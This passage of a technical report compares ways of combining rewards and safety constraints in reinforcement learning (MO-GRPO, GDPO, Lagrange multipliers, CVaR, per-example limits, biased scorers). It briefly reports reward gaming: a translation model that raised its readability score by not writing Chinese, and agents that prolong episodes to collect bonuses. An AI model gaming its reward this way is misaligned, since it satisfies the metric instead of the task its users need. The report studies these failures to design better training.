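Summing first also favours whichever signal varies most within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how closely the advantage follows each reward. For $K$ uncorrelated rewards, equal weights and a very large group, the correlation between reward $j$ and the advantage is

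$$\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}\ \text{ after summing first,}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\ \text{ after separate normalisation.}$$

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. Their correlations with the sum are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the reward with the wider spread. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

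The first test compared plain GRPO with MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, on a task with 50 possible actions and three rewards. All three rewards favoured the same actions on average, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Plain GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. Because the rewards favoured the same actions, the test shows that separate normalisation can recover a clean signal that a noisy one would otherwise mask, but not how it handles rewards that conflict.

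In the translation tests, the rewards did conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under plain GRPO, the model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese at all. Non-Chinese output rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. A larger model acting as judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's in 33.2% of cases, and the MO-GRPO model's in 71.7%.

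But most of this gap came from a faulty reward. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese text, the share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates became 71.5% and 74.0%.

In another comparison, on translation into Japanese, Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation on an older dataset and kept those values fixed during training. This worked almost as well as normalising within each group. Dividing by fixed standard deviations is the same as choosing fixed weights, so a composite reward with sensibly scaled terms can provide much of the same benefit. However, the scales differ between datasets, which they warn can make learning unstable.

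Separate normalisation solves one problem with fixed weights. Doubling the task reward made a collision weight of 41 too small for the delivery robot, but if the task reward is normalised separately, doubling it has no effect because its standard deviation doubles too.

MO-GRPO can also balance objectives too evenly. In a test where answer quality conflicted with a target length, it left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the correct outcome when two important objectives conflict, though it also means that training achieved very little. They acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when objectives differ in priority, giving safety and style as an example.

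### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

GDPO normalises each reward within its group, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. It then normalises these sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Some training runs failed to converge without this last step.

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call external tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so that total rewards of 1 and 2 would affect training differently. That version reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

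In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The table shows results on AIME, an American competition exam.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over-length before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
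| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO while shortening the answers more. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, it produced fewer over-length answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, tied in one, and less accurate in four, where the gap was always less than one percentage point.

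Changing a reward's weight didn't reliably change its influence on the model. On the 7B model, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how many answers were too long, whichever method Liu and colleagues used. The number clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. The researchers attribute this to the objectives' unequal difficulty, since a model can learn to write short answers much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems.

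Giving the length reward only to correct answers, which amounts to multiplying it by the correctness reward, improved control. With GDPO, AIME accuracy then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, higher than before training, and 12.3% of answers were over-length. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% over-length. The design of the reward therefore mattered, as well as whether the signals were combined before or after normalisation.

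On programming problems with a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GDPO and GRPO passed almost the same share of tests. GDPO had fewer bugs and fewer over-length answers on all four benchmarks. On CodeContests, both passed 65.6% of tests, but GDPO's programs failed to compile or crashed in 2.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% for GRPO.

Other researchers have found similar effects. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without correct answers, rewarding them for their own confidence and for agreement between answers. When they summed the rewards before normalising, confidence dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy drifted down. Even with separate normalisation, their model degenerated after about 240 steps unless they added another safeguard. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for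 accuracy and for how many tokens it produced at once. Normalising these rewards separately produced fewer near-ties between answers and made training steadier.

### What a shared denominator does to multipliers

All these tests used fixed weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* adds multipliers that follow the constraint errors, and calculates what happens to them if the code sums first. Each signal's deviation from its mean equals its standard deviation times its normalised value, so

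$$S_i-\bar S=\lambda_r\sigma_r Z_{r,i}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\sigma_k Z_{k,i}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_S$ turns this into the advantage. The effective weight of signal $j$, meaning the weight on its normalised value, is therefore

$$\tilde\lambda_j=\frac{\lambda_j\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}$$

The denominator $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier. If the signals are uncorrelated, it is

$$\sigma_S=\sqrt{\lambda_r^2\sigma_r^2+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k^2\sigma_k^2}$$

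Otherwise it also depends on the correlations between them. Changing one multiplier therefore changes the effective weight of every signal.

Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 2 and a weight of 1, the collision signal has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the disturbance signal has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a multiplier of 10. The table shows what happens when the collision multiplier doubles, if the signals are uncorrelated.

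| Collision multiplier | Effective weight of task | Effective weight of collisions | Effective weight of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

The effective weight of the collision signal rises by only about 10%, while the weights of the other two signals fall by 45%. With uncorrelated signals, no effective weight can exceed 1, so a large multiplier works mainly by weakening the other signals. If only one signal varies within a group, its multiplier cancels out.

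The paper describes this as a change in the relative weighting of the other signals, which overstates what happens within one group. Task and disturbance keep their 2:1 ratio in the table, because both have the same denominator. The paper's own derivative shows the same thing. If $N_k$ is the gradient contribution of cost $k$ and $D$ is the combined gradient before division, the policy gradient $g=D/\sigma_S$ responds to a multiplier by

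$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda_k}=-\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S}+\frac{D}{\sigma_S^3}\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,c_k)$$

The first term pushes against the cost, as intended. The second changes the length of the whole update, usually shortening it, because answers with a high cost tend to have a low total.

Across a batch, however, raising the collision multiplier can shift the balance, because it weakens the disturbance signal only in groups where collisions vary.

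Within a group, summing first also preserves the trade-off that the multipliers set in the original units, an advantage that the formula for effective weights does not show. In those units, summing first gives signal $j$ a weight of $\lambda_j/\sigma_S$, which divides every multiplier by the same number. Separate normalisation gives it a weight of $\lambda_j/\sigma_j$, so the multipliers set the trade-off in units of standard deviations instead. Deciding which is better in practice requires experiments.

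### Lava and batteries

The first experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses a 10-by-10 grid in which a fifth of the tiles are lava. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Its battery loses 5% at every step and regains 20% when the agent stands still. The two costs are for stepping on lava and for letting the battery fall below 10%, each with a threshold of 0.01. Training runs for 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, with five random seeds.

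With separate normalisation, both costs rose towards their thresholds, so the agent used its allowance to reach more goals. Summing the signals before normalisation pushed both costs almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though their multipliers were small. The resulting policies were safer than required but less successful at the task, and results varied more between seeds.

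A sweep of fixed weights showed the same pattern. When the code summed the signals before normalising them, a lava weight of only 0.01 removed nearly all contact with lava. This is probably because an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so only the costs vary within many groups, and normalisation then enlarges even a tiny penalty. With separate normalisation, the lava rate fell gradually as the weight rose.

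### Driving

The driving experiments used Navhard, the difficult part of the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned four seconds of driving at a time. The score multiplies several pass-or-fail safety checks by an average of progress, comfort and similar measures, so failing any check gives zero for that scene. Navhard's first stage uses real scenes, and its second uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts slightly out of position and has to recover.

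The constrained methods had a target of at most 1% violations for each of three rules: no at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, and driving in the right direction. The tuned fixed weights included 0.8 for the drivable-area rule, which the model broke most often before reinforcement learning.

| Training | First-stage score | Second-stage score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
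| GRPO, product reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, equal weights, summed first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, equal weights, normalised separately | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| GRPO, tuned weights, summed first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| GRPO, tuned weights, normalised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, multipliers, summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, multipliers, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO, product reward | 0.589 | 0.415 |
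| PPO, multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate normalisation scored higher in all three pairs, at both stages. But the multipliers made a bigger difference than the order of normalising and combining. Without them, every method scored lower than the model had before reinforcement learning. The product reward did badly even though it is the test score itself, probably because a single failed check erases all information about how well the car drove otherwise.

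The training curves show that the multipliers lost influence when the code summed the signals before normalising them. The multiplier for the drivable area came close to its maximum and the weight on the task reward fell close to zero, yet the model kept improving its progress along the route and never reached 99% compliance in training. Summing first enforced this cost too weakly, whereas in the grid it had enforced the costs too strictly, so the direction of the error depends on which signals vary within the groups.

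When the signals were normalised separately, compliance responded within about 1,000 steps, but it reached only 92.8% on the first-stage test and 83.0% on the second. Summing the signals before normalisation gave 88.7% and 78.4%. Neither version met its threshold on the test scenes.

PPO with multipliers, usually called PPO-Lagrangian, had the best second-stage score. It also avoided at-fault collisions more often, in 98.6% of first-stage scenes against 95.7% for GRPO with separate normalisation, though it made less progress along the route. Its critics for the reward and each cost are built on a second network as large as the policy. The driving results therefore support keeping the signals separate and adjusting the weights, but they don't show that GRPO is the best way to do so. The paper gives only one score per method, so small gaps such as 0.774 against 0.743 are hard to judge.

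*SafeDojo* (2026) has since adopted the same combination of separate normalisation and a learned multiplier for robots controlled by vision-language models.

### School mathematics

The last experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and reversed the usual roles by making short answers the task reward and correctness a constraint. The other constraints required the right format and a whole number as the answer. The required share of correct answers was 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest.

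| Method | Correct, 1.5B model | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model | Average tokens, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, multipliers, normalised separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |
| GRPO, multipliers, summed first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| PPO, multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 |

Separate normalisation with multipliers gave the most correct answers on the two smaller models and came just behind PPO on the largest. All the constrained methods met their thresholds on the training problems, according to the paper, but none reached the required correctness on the test problems.

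GDPO also normalises the signals separately before combining them, so the order of these steps can't explain its lower scores. It had no thresholds to meet, and the largest model's answers were half as long with GDPO as with separate normalisation and multipliers. Since the task was to give short answers, the two methods mostly led to different trade-offs.

### What separate normalisation costs

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* acknowledges that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian exactly. Suppose the delivery robot makes 16 trips, eight by Short and eight by Long, and one of the Short trips ends in a collision. The task reward then has a standard deviation of 2.07 and the collision cost one of 0.25. With a task weight of 1 and a collision multiplier of 5, a collision counts in the update as much as $5\times2.07/0.25$, or about 41 points of task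 reward. With two collisions, the standard deviation of the collision cost rises to 0.34 and each collision counts as much as about 30 points. The trade-off thus changes with chance events in a single group.

A learned multiplier can partly compensate, because its update still compares the average cost with the threshold in the original units. If training converges, the constraint holds regardless of the trade-off made during training. The policy may still earn less reward than the best feasible policy, because the weights differed slightly between groups.

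The same example shows that rare violations get more weight. The next table gives the normalised cost in a group of 16 answers, the group size used in the driving experiments.

| Violations among 16 answers | Value for a violation | Value for a compliant answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none |
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.25 | 4.00 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 2.24 |
| 8 | +0.97 | −0.97 | 1.94 |
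| 16 | 0 | none | none |

A single violation carries about twice the penalty of one among eight. This may be welcome for a rare, serious hazard, but it also magnifies false alarms. If a faulty detector flags one harmless answer out of 16, that answer gets the full value of 3.75. When all 16 answers break the rule, the cost gives the model no guidance, although summing first has the same weakness.

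Scaling up the penalty for a rare violation doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, points out that GDPO can give a positive total advantage to a conversation that contains a safety violation, if its other scores are high enough. That paper uses five signals and groups of ten conversations. If only one conversation in a group contains a violation, its normalised score on that signal is −2.85, so with equal weights, scores of +0.75 on each of the other four signals would outweigh it.

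Separate normalisation also does not correct for two signals that measure the same thing. If two detectors respond to every collision, their costs are identical, and each adds a full penalty. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the size of advantages for correlations between rewards. But when combined with GDPO, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so the collision still counts twice relative to everything else.

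## What each constraint measures

A multiplier responds to the gap between a measured cost and its threshold, so if the measurement is wrong, training enforces the wrong limit. The designer has to define the cost, find a way to predict violations, and decide whether the limit applies to the average trip or to every trip.

### Yes/no costs and graded costs

If a cost is 1 at each step with a violation and 0 otherwise, its average is the share of steps with a violation, and the threshold is the largest share the designer allows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) recommend this form for video game characters. Two of their requirements are to look at a marker 90% of the time and to stay out of lava 99% of the time, which give thresholds of 0.10 and 0.01. To require the opposite behaviour, the designer replaces the cost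 $c$ with $1-c$. Reversing the sign of a penalty would instead turn it into a bonus, and an agent may prolong an episode to collect more bonuses.

A graded cost records how bad a violation is, for example by measuring the force of a collision. Its threshold is harder to interpret, because the same average force could come from constant light contact or from an occasional crash. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated robots in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the typical range of costs. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) also set the limit in their Safety Gym tests to the average cost of an unconstrained agent. That average is a usable benchmark, but it doesn't show how much harm is acceptable.

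Yes/no costs ignore severity, so brushing against a box counts the same as hitting a child. When averaged over steps, they also measure how long violations last rather than how many occur. A robot that leans on a wall for 100 steps has the same cost as one that hits 100 people for one step each. A designer can capture some differences in severity with several yes/no costs, for example by allowing contact on 5% of trips but contact above walking speed on only 0.1%. Both limits are easy to understand, but the agent will encounter very few examples of the more serious violation.

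### Predicting rare violations

Many algorithms train a separate critic for each cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, while a cost critic that underestimates can lead to an unsafe policy. If the delivery robot's critic puts every collision cost at 40% of its true value, the routes keep their order, but Short's cost appears to be 0.04, within the limit of 0.05. The paper's method trains several cost critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so the cost estimate is higher when the critics disagree. This also rules out some safe policies.

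Cost critics tend to underestimate cost, according to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026). One reason is that some algorithms estimate future cost using the next action with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.10, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low. The lower estimate is 0.05 three quarters of the time and 0.15 otherwise, so it averages 0.075. To counter this bias, the paper proposes keeping a memory of high-cost regions and adding an extra cost when the agent returns to them.

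Rare violations make the critic even harder to train. If one trip in a thousand ends in a collision, about 90% of batches of 100 trips contain no collision. When one does happen, the cost appears only at impact, although the mistake may have come many steps earlier. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads the cost over the earlier steps according to how much each one raised the predicted chance of failure. This leaves the total cost, and therefore the best policy, unchanged but gives the critic many more non-zero costs to learn from. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead replays rare, extreme experiences more often during training.

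Neither method helps if the data contain no violations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step example with a threshold of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The agent learns from a model whose data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. The agent takes the unsafe action, and the real cost raises the multiplier after every round. The policy never changes, because any multiplier times a predicted cost of zero is zero.

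### Averages and tails

A limit on average cost can permit rare disasters even when the cost is measured perfectly. Suppose one robot scrapes something on every trip, at a cost of 0.05 each time. Another makes 99 trips without contact and seriously injures someone on the hundredth, at a cost of 5. Both average 0.05 per trip, so both meet or both exceed any limit on the average.

| Measure | Robot that scrapes on every trip | Robot with one serious accident in 100 trips |
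|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of the worst 10% of trips | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Worst trip | 0.05 | 5 |

Both robots meet an average limit of 0.05, and a multiplier would treat them identically. A limit on the worst 10% of trips separates them. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which for a total cost $C$ and a worst share $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\right]\right\}$$

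For the second robot and $\alpha=0.1$, the minimum is at $\nu=0$, which gives $0.05/0.1=0.50$.

A stricter limit requires $C\le d$ on every trip. Another option is to limit the expected future cost from every state. Suppose all of the second robot's accidents happen in an alley it uses on 5% of its trips, and one in five of those trips injures someone. When the robot enters the alley, its expected cost is $0.2\times5=1$, or 20 times the limit, so checking the limit at every state would show that the alley is the problem.

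Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that standard evaluations report only the average cost per episode. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and used the worst 10% of episodes to identify policies that were safe only on average. *BCPPO* (2026) deliberately creates such cases by adding occasional cost spikes to a small running cost. In its evaluation, each trained policy ran only 20 test episodes, so a measure of the worst 5% rested on a single episode.

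### A limit on every trajectory

Sootla and colleagues treat the threshold as a budget that the agent spends during an episode, and they add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. In this report's notation, with $\gamma_c$ as the discount factor for costs,

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c},\qquad \tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0\end{cases}$$

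Their own experiments don't discount the cost, so $z_t$ only counts down. The agent receives the task reward while some budget is left, and a penalty of $n$ at every step after that. If $n$ were infinite, any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected return infinitely bad, so a policy with a finite return would have to stay within the budget with probability one. Training has to use a finite $n$, so it only approximates this guarantee.

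The method combines the two designs. The agent learns from one composite reward with an ordinary algorithm and needs no multiplier or cost critic, but its state still includes the cost as a separate number. Without that number, the agent was too cautious on a double pendulum (a swinging arm with two joints), leaving part of its budget unused and doing worse at the task.

Sootla and colleagues tested 100 trajectories for each of five training runs on a simpler pendulum with a budget of 30. All three algorithms they adapted kept their trajectories within the budget, while the multiplier methods and Achiam and colleagues' algorithm produced violations. Even 500 trajectories without a violation can't establish that an algorithm stays within the budget with probability one, since the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level.

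A limit on average safety violations allows an agent to prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others. On the double pendulum, policies trained with multipliers did this and still met the limit on average. On some trajectories, the agent behaved much like one trained without constraints. The environment was deterministic, so randomness in it can't explain the difference.

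In Safety Gym, a few trajectories exceeded the budget even with the new method, and its average task score was lower than with multipliers. A CVaR limit came close on those tasks but still left a significant number of outliers, and it failed on a robot-arm task. The penalty needs some tuning. On the double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced outliers, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced new ones. Sootla and colleagues tested only one constraint at a time, and their method doesn't prevent violations during training.

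### A limit in every state

A single multiplier applies the same weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this makes a policy too cautious in safe states and too lax in dangerous ones. The paper's method, ALaM, defines $F(s)$ as the discounted number of future violations from state $s$, with a target of zero. A neural network outputs a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state.

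Updating such a network in the usual way is unstable, because a correction for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states. A state next to an obstacle can raise the penalty in a safe area nearby, and later training can erase a penalty that is still needed. ALaM instead calculates a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\}$$

and trains the network to match the targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. It also adds a penalty on the square of $F(s)$, which acts on the policy before the multipliers have caught up. The factor $\rho$ sets the strength of this penalty and grows by 1% at a time, up to 5, while violations remain too large.

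The tests covered eight simulated tasks with five training runs each. In the learning curves, ALaM combined low costs with high returns, while a single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. ALaM was also less stable without its supervised targets. The learned multipliers made physical sense. At higher speeds, they rose around obstacles, where the robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, where it would soon leave.

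The experiments relaxed the strict limit, though, allowing $F(s)$ to reach 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. A state can therefore satisfy the constraint even with a one-in-ten chance of a single violation at the next step. The convergence proof also assumes that the expected reward is concave in the policy and that $F$ is convex, conditions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

### A limit for every training example

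Language models have a similar problem, since a model can refuse most harmful requests and still reliably help with a few unusual ones. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives every training example its own constraint and multiplier. The method uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, rather than reinforcement learning.

In the safety experiment, the model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Its probability of refusing had to be above one threshold for each harmful request and below another for each harmless request. The table gives the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples and the distance from the reference model.

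| Method | Worst 5% | Distance from helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on each example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

In a separate test on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues tried to get the same effect by tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty. Both changes reduced the average violation, but the largest violations remained.

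The last column of the table is surprising because a model that meets the limit on every example also meets it on average. With equal thresholds, the best model under an average limit should therefore be at least as close to the reference model as the best model under a per-example limit. Hounie and colleagues attribute the result to a single multiplier that penalises easy examples too much. But a perfect solution to the average problem wouldn't have this weakness, so at least part of the gap must come from imperfect training or differences between training and test data.

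Some examples may also be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy. An optional version of the method allows individual limits to be loosened but penalizes doing so. This version improves helpfulness but lowers the refusal rate.

### When the scorer is biased

A simulator can count collisions exactly, but the constraint costs for a language model are usually scores based on another model's judgement. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) studied what happens when those scores have the wrong average. The paper is a single-author preprint on a 2-billion-parameter model, and an AI agent wrote and ran the code under the author's direction.

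Han trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, under two constraints, each with a 10% threshold. One limited harmful assistance, and the other limited refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal). An open model with 4 billion parameters estimated the probability that each response was harmful or a refusal.

Let $h$ be the true rate of a violation, $\varepsilon$ its threshold and $b$ the scorer's bias, so that the measured rate is $h+b$. The multiplier stops changing in only three cases:

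- It settles between zero and its cap, where $h+b=\varepsilon$ and the true rate is therefore $\varepsilon-b$.
- It stays at zero, which requires $h\le\varepsilon-b$.
- It stays at its cap, which requires $h\ge\varepsilon-b$.

The scorer's average refusal probability on harmless training requests was 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02, so it overestimated refusals by 0.16. With that bias, meeting the limit of 0.10 would have required a true refusal rate of $0.10-0.16=-0.06$, which is impossible. The multiplier therefore kept rising, and the pressure to refuse less made the limit on harmful answers harder to meet.

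GRPO caused a separate problem. On a harmful request, the base reward is $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the harm score of answer $i$. Adding the penalty $\lambda p_i$ gives

$$r_i=1-(1+\lambda)p_i,\qquad \bar r=1-(1+\lambda)\bar p,\qquad \sigma_r=(1+\lambda)\sigma_p$$

and the standardised advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}=\frac{-(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\sigma_p}=-\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\sigma_p}$$

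The multiplier cancels out completely, however high it rises.

Han fitted a map from raw scores to probabilities on a few hundred labelled training responses to correct the bias. The map preserves the order of the scores but can create ties, so Han kept the raw scores in the base reward to tell similar answers apart and used the corrected probabilities in the penalty and the multiplier update. To keep the multiplier from cancelling, Han either normalised each signal separately or left the advantages undivided. The table gives averages over three training runs.

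| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Separate normalisation, uncalibrated budget | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Separate normalisation, calibrated budget | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Undivided advantages, no budget | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Undivided advantages, uncalibrated budget | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Undivided advantages, calibrated budget | 6.1% | 4.0% |

The harm figures come from 1,037 adversarial prompts that Han kept out of training. Separate normalisation with a calibrated budget gave less harm than standard GRPO in all three runs. Keeping the standard GRPO advantage with a calibrated budget gave 10.2% harm, no better than using no budget. On HADES, a benchmark of harmful requests hidden in images, harm fell from 28.9% with standard GRPO to 12.8% with the calibrated budget.

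The safer model also refused more harmless requests, with over-refusal rising from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 held-out queries. On a larger pool of 400 that included those 100, over-refusal was only 1% to 2%. A difference of about three queries in 100 is too small to measure the side effect precisely.

Han tested the theory about bias by distorting the scores of another scorer, Jev, without changing their order. When the scores were too high, both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in every run. When the scores were too low, the multipliers fell to zero and the harm rate was 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores. This is strong evidence that the level of the scores matters separately from their ranking.

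The exact harm rates are less certain, because the same language model labelled the calibration data and judged the final answers. With undivided advantages, calibrating with another model's labels gave a similar harm rate, 6.6% instead of 6.1%. But a judge that also received the images gave higher harm rates. In one run, calibration reduced the rate from 20.8% to 12.6% according to that judge, and from 12.7% to 7.1% according to the main judge.

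The 10% threshold applies to the training prompts, which Han chose because the original model sometimes answered them harmfully and sometimes didn't. Calibration therefore also doesn't guarantee that the threshold will hold for new requests. On the held-out prompts, standard GRPO was already below 10% without any budget.

### Whether a composite reward avoids the problem

With fixed weights, adding the same error to every cost changes nothing. If the delivery robot's detector overstates each route's collision cost by 0.03, all three composite scores fall by the same amount and the robot picks the same route. A multiplier would instead hold the true collision cost at 0.02, well below the limit of 0.05. (The advantage of fixed weights can disappear if episodes vary in length, because an extra penalty at every step encourages the agent to finish early.)

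Errors that differ between routes affect both designs. Suppose the detector misses half of all collisions. With a fixed collision weight of 60 and no disturbance weight, Short should score 4 and Long 6, but the missed collisions raise Short's score to 7, so the robot takes Short. The robot also takes Short with a collision multiplier that starts at zero, because Short's measured cost is 0.05, exactly at the limit, so the multiplier never rises.

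Han's results allow a rough comparison. The table gives the harm rate for one training run per setting, all with undivided advantages.

| Scorer | No budget | Fixed harm weight of 2 | Uncalibrated budget | Calibrated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 12.2% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Open model | 13.3% | 9.7% | 12.7% | 7.1% |

Switching from Jev to the more biased open model raised harm by 1.6 points with the fixed weight and by 5.1 points with the uncalibrated budget. The bias therefore affected the composite reward less here, although the calibrated budget did better with both scorers. The comparison isn't exact, because the fixed-weight run with Jev also had a small penalty for refusals. The weight of 2 also came from the peak of a multiplier in an earlier run with Jev. A fixed weight of 1.42, the value at which that multiplier settled, left harm at 12.0%.

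A composite reward gives less warning when the scores are wrong, because its fixed weights don't change with the scores. If a refusal multiplier keeps rising while a manual check finds few refusals, an engineer has reason to suspect the scorer. But multipliers reveal only some errors. When scores are too low, the multiplier falls to zero, just as it would if the policy easily met the limit. An engineer can find errors in either direction by comparing scores with a few hundred labelled answers, which works equally well for a composite reward.

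## Conflicts between the task and the constraints

A policy change can improve performance on the task but worsen a safety measure. For example, a language model could be more helpful by answering a harmful request. Accurate safety measurements don't determine which way to change the policy in such cases.

### When two gradients conflict

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar et al., 2020) calls two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their inner product negative. A small step that improves one objective by following its gradient then makes the other objective worse.

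Suppose a policy has two parameters. The task reward rises fastest in the direction $g_r=(1,0)$, and the collision cost falls fastest in the direction $g_s=(-0.6,0.8)$. Both directions have length 1, and they conflict because their inner product is negative (−0.6). A small step raises the reward in proportion to its inner product with $g_r$ and lowers the collision cost in proportion to its inner product with $g_s$.

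| Update | Direction | Effect on task | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task direction alone | (1, 0) | +1.00 | −0.60 |
| Sum of both directions | (0.4, 0.8) | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Sum with doubled safety weight | (−0.2, 1.6) | −0.20 | +1.40 |
| Projected task direction | (0.64, 0.48) | +0.64 | 0 |

Adding the task and safety signals with equal weight improves both task performance and safety, even though the signals conflict. With a safety weight of $w$, the effect is $1-0.6w$ on the task and $w-0.6$ on safety, so both improve at any weight between 0.6 and 1.67. Doubling the safety weight from 1 to 2 puts it outside that range and harms the task.

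The last row removes the part of the task direction that points against safety:

$$g_r'=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s=(1,0)+0.6\,(-0.6,0.8)=(0.64,0.48)$$

This leaves the collision cost unchanged only to first order. A longer step can still change it, because the gradient changes along the way.

The best row depends on the threshold. A policy that collides too often may have to give up some reward to become feasible, so the third row is reasonable in that case. The first row is acceptable for a policy far below the threshold.

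### Projecting every gradient

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, takes one gradient per objective and has no thresholds. It compares each gradient with the others in random order, projects it as above only when the two conflict (their inner product is negative), and adds up the results.

In the worked example, PCGrad also projects the safety gradient, which becomes (0, 0.8). The two projected gradients add up to (0.64, 1.28), which is 1.6 times the plain sum. When two conflicting gradients have the same length, PCGrad therefore lengthens the step without changing its direction.

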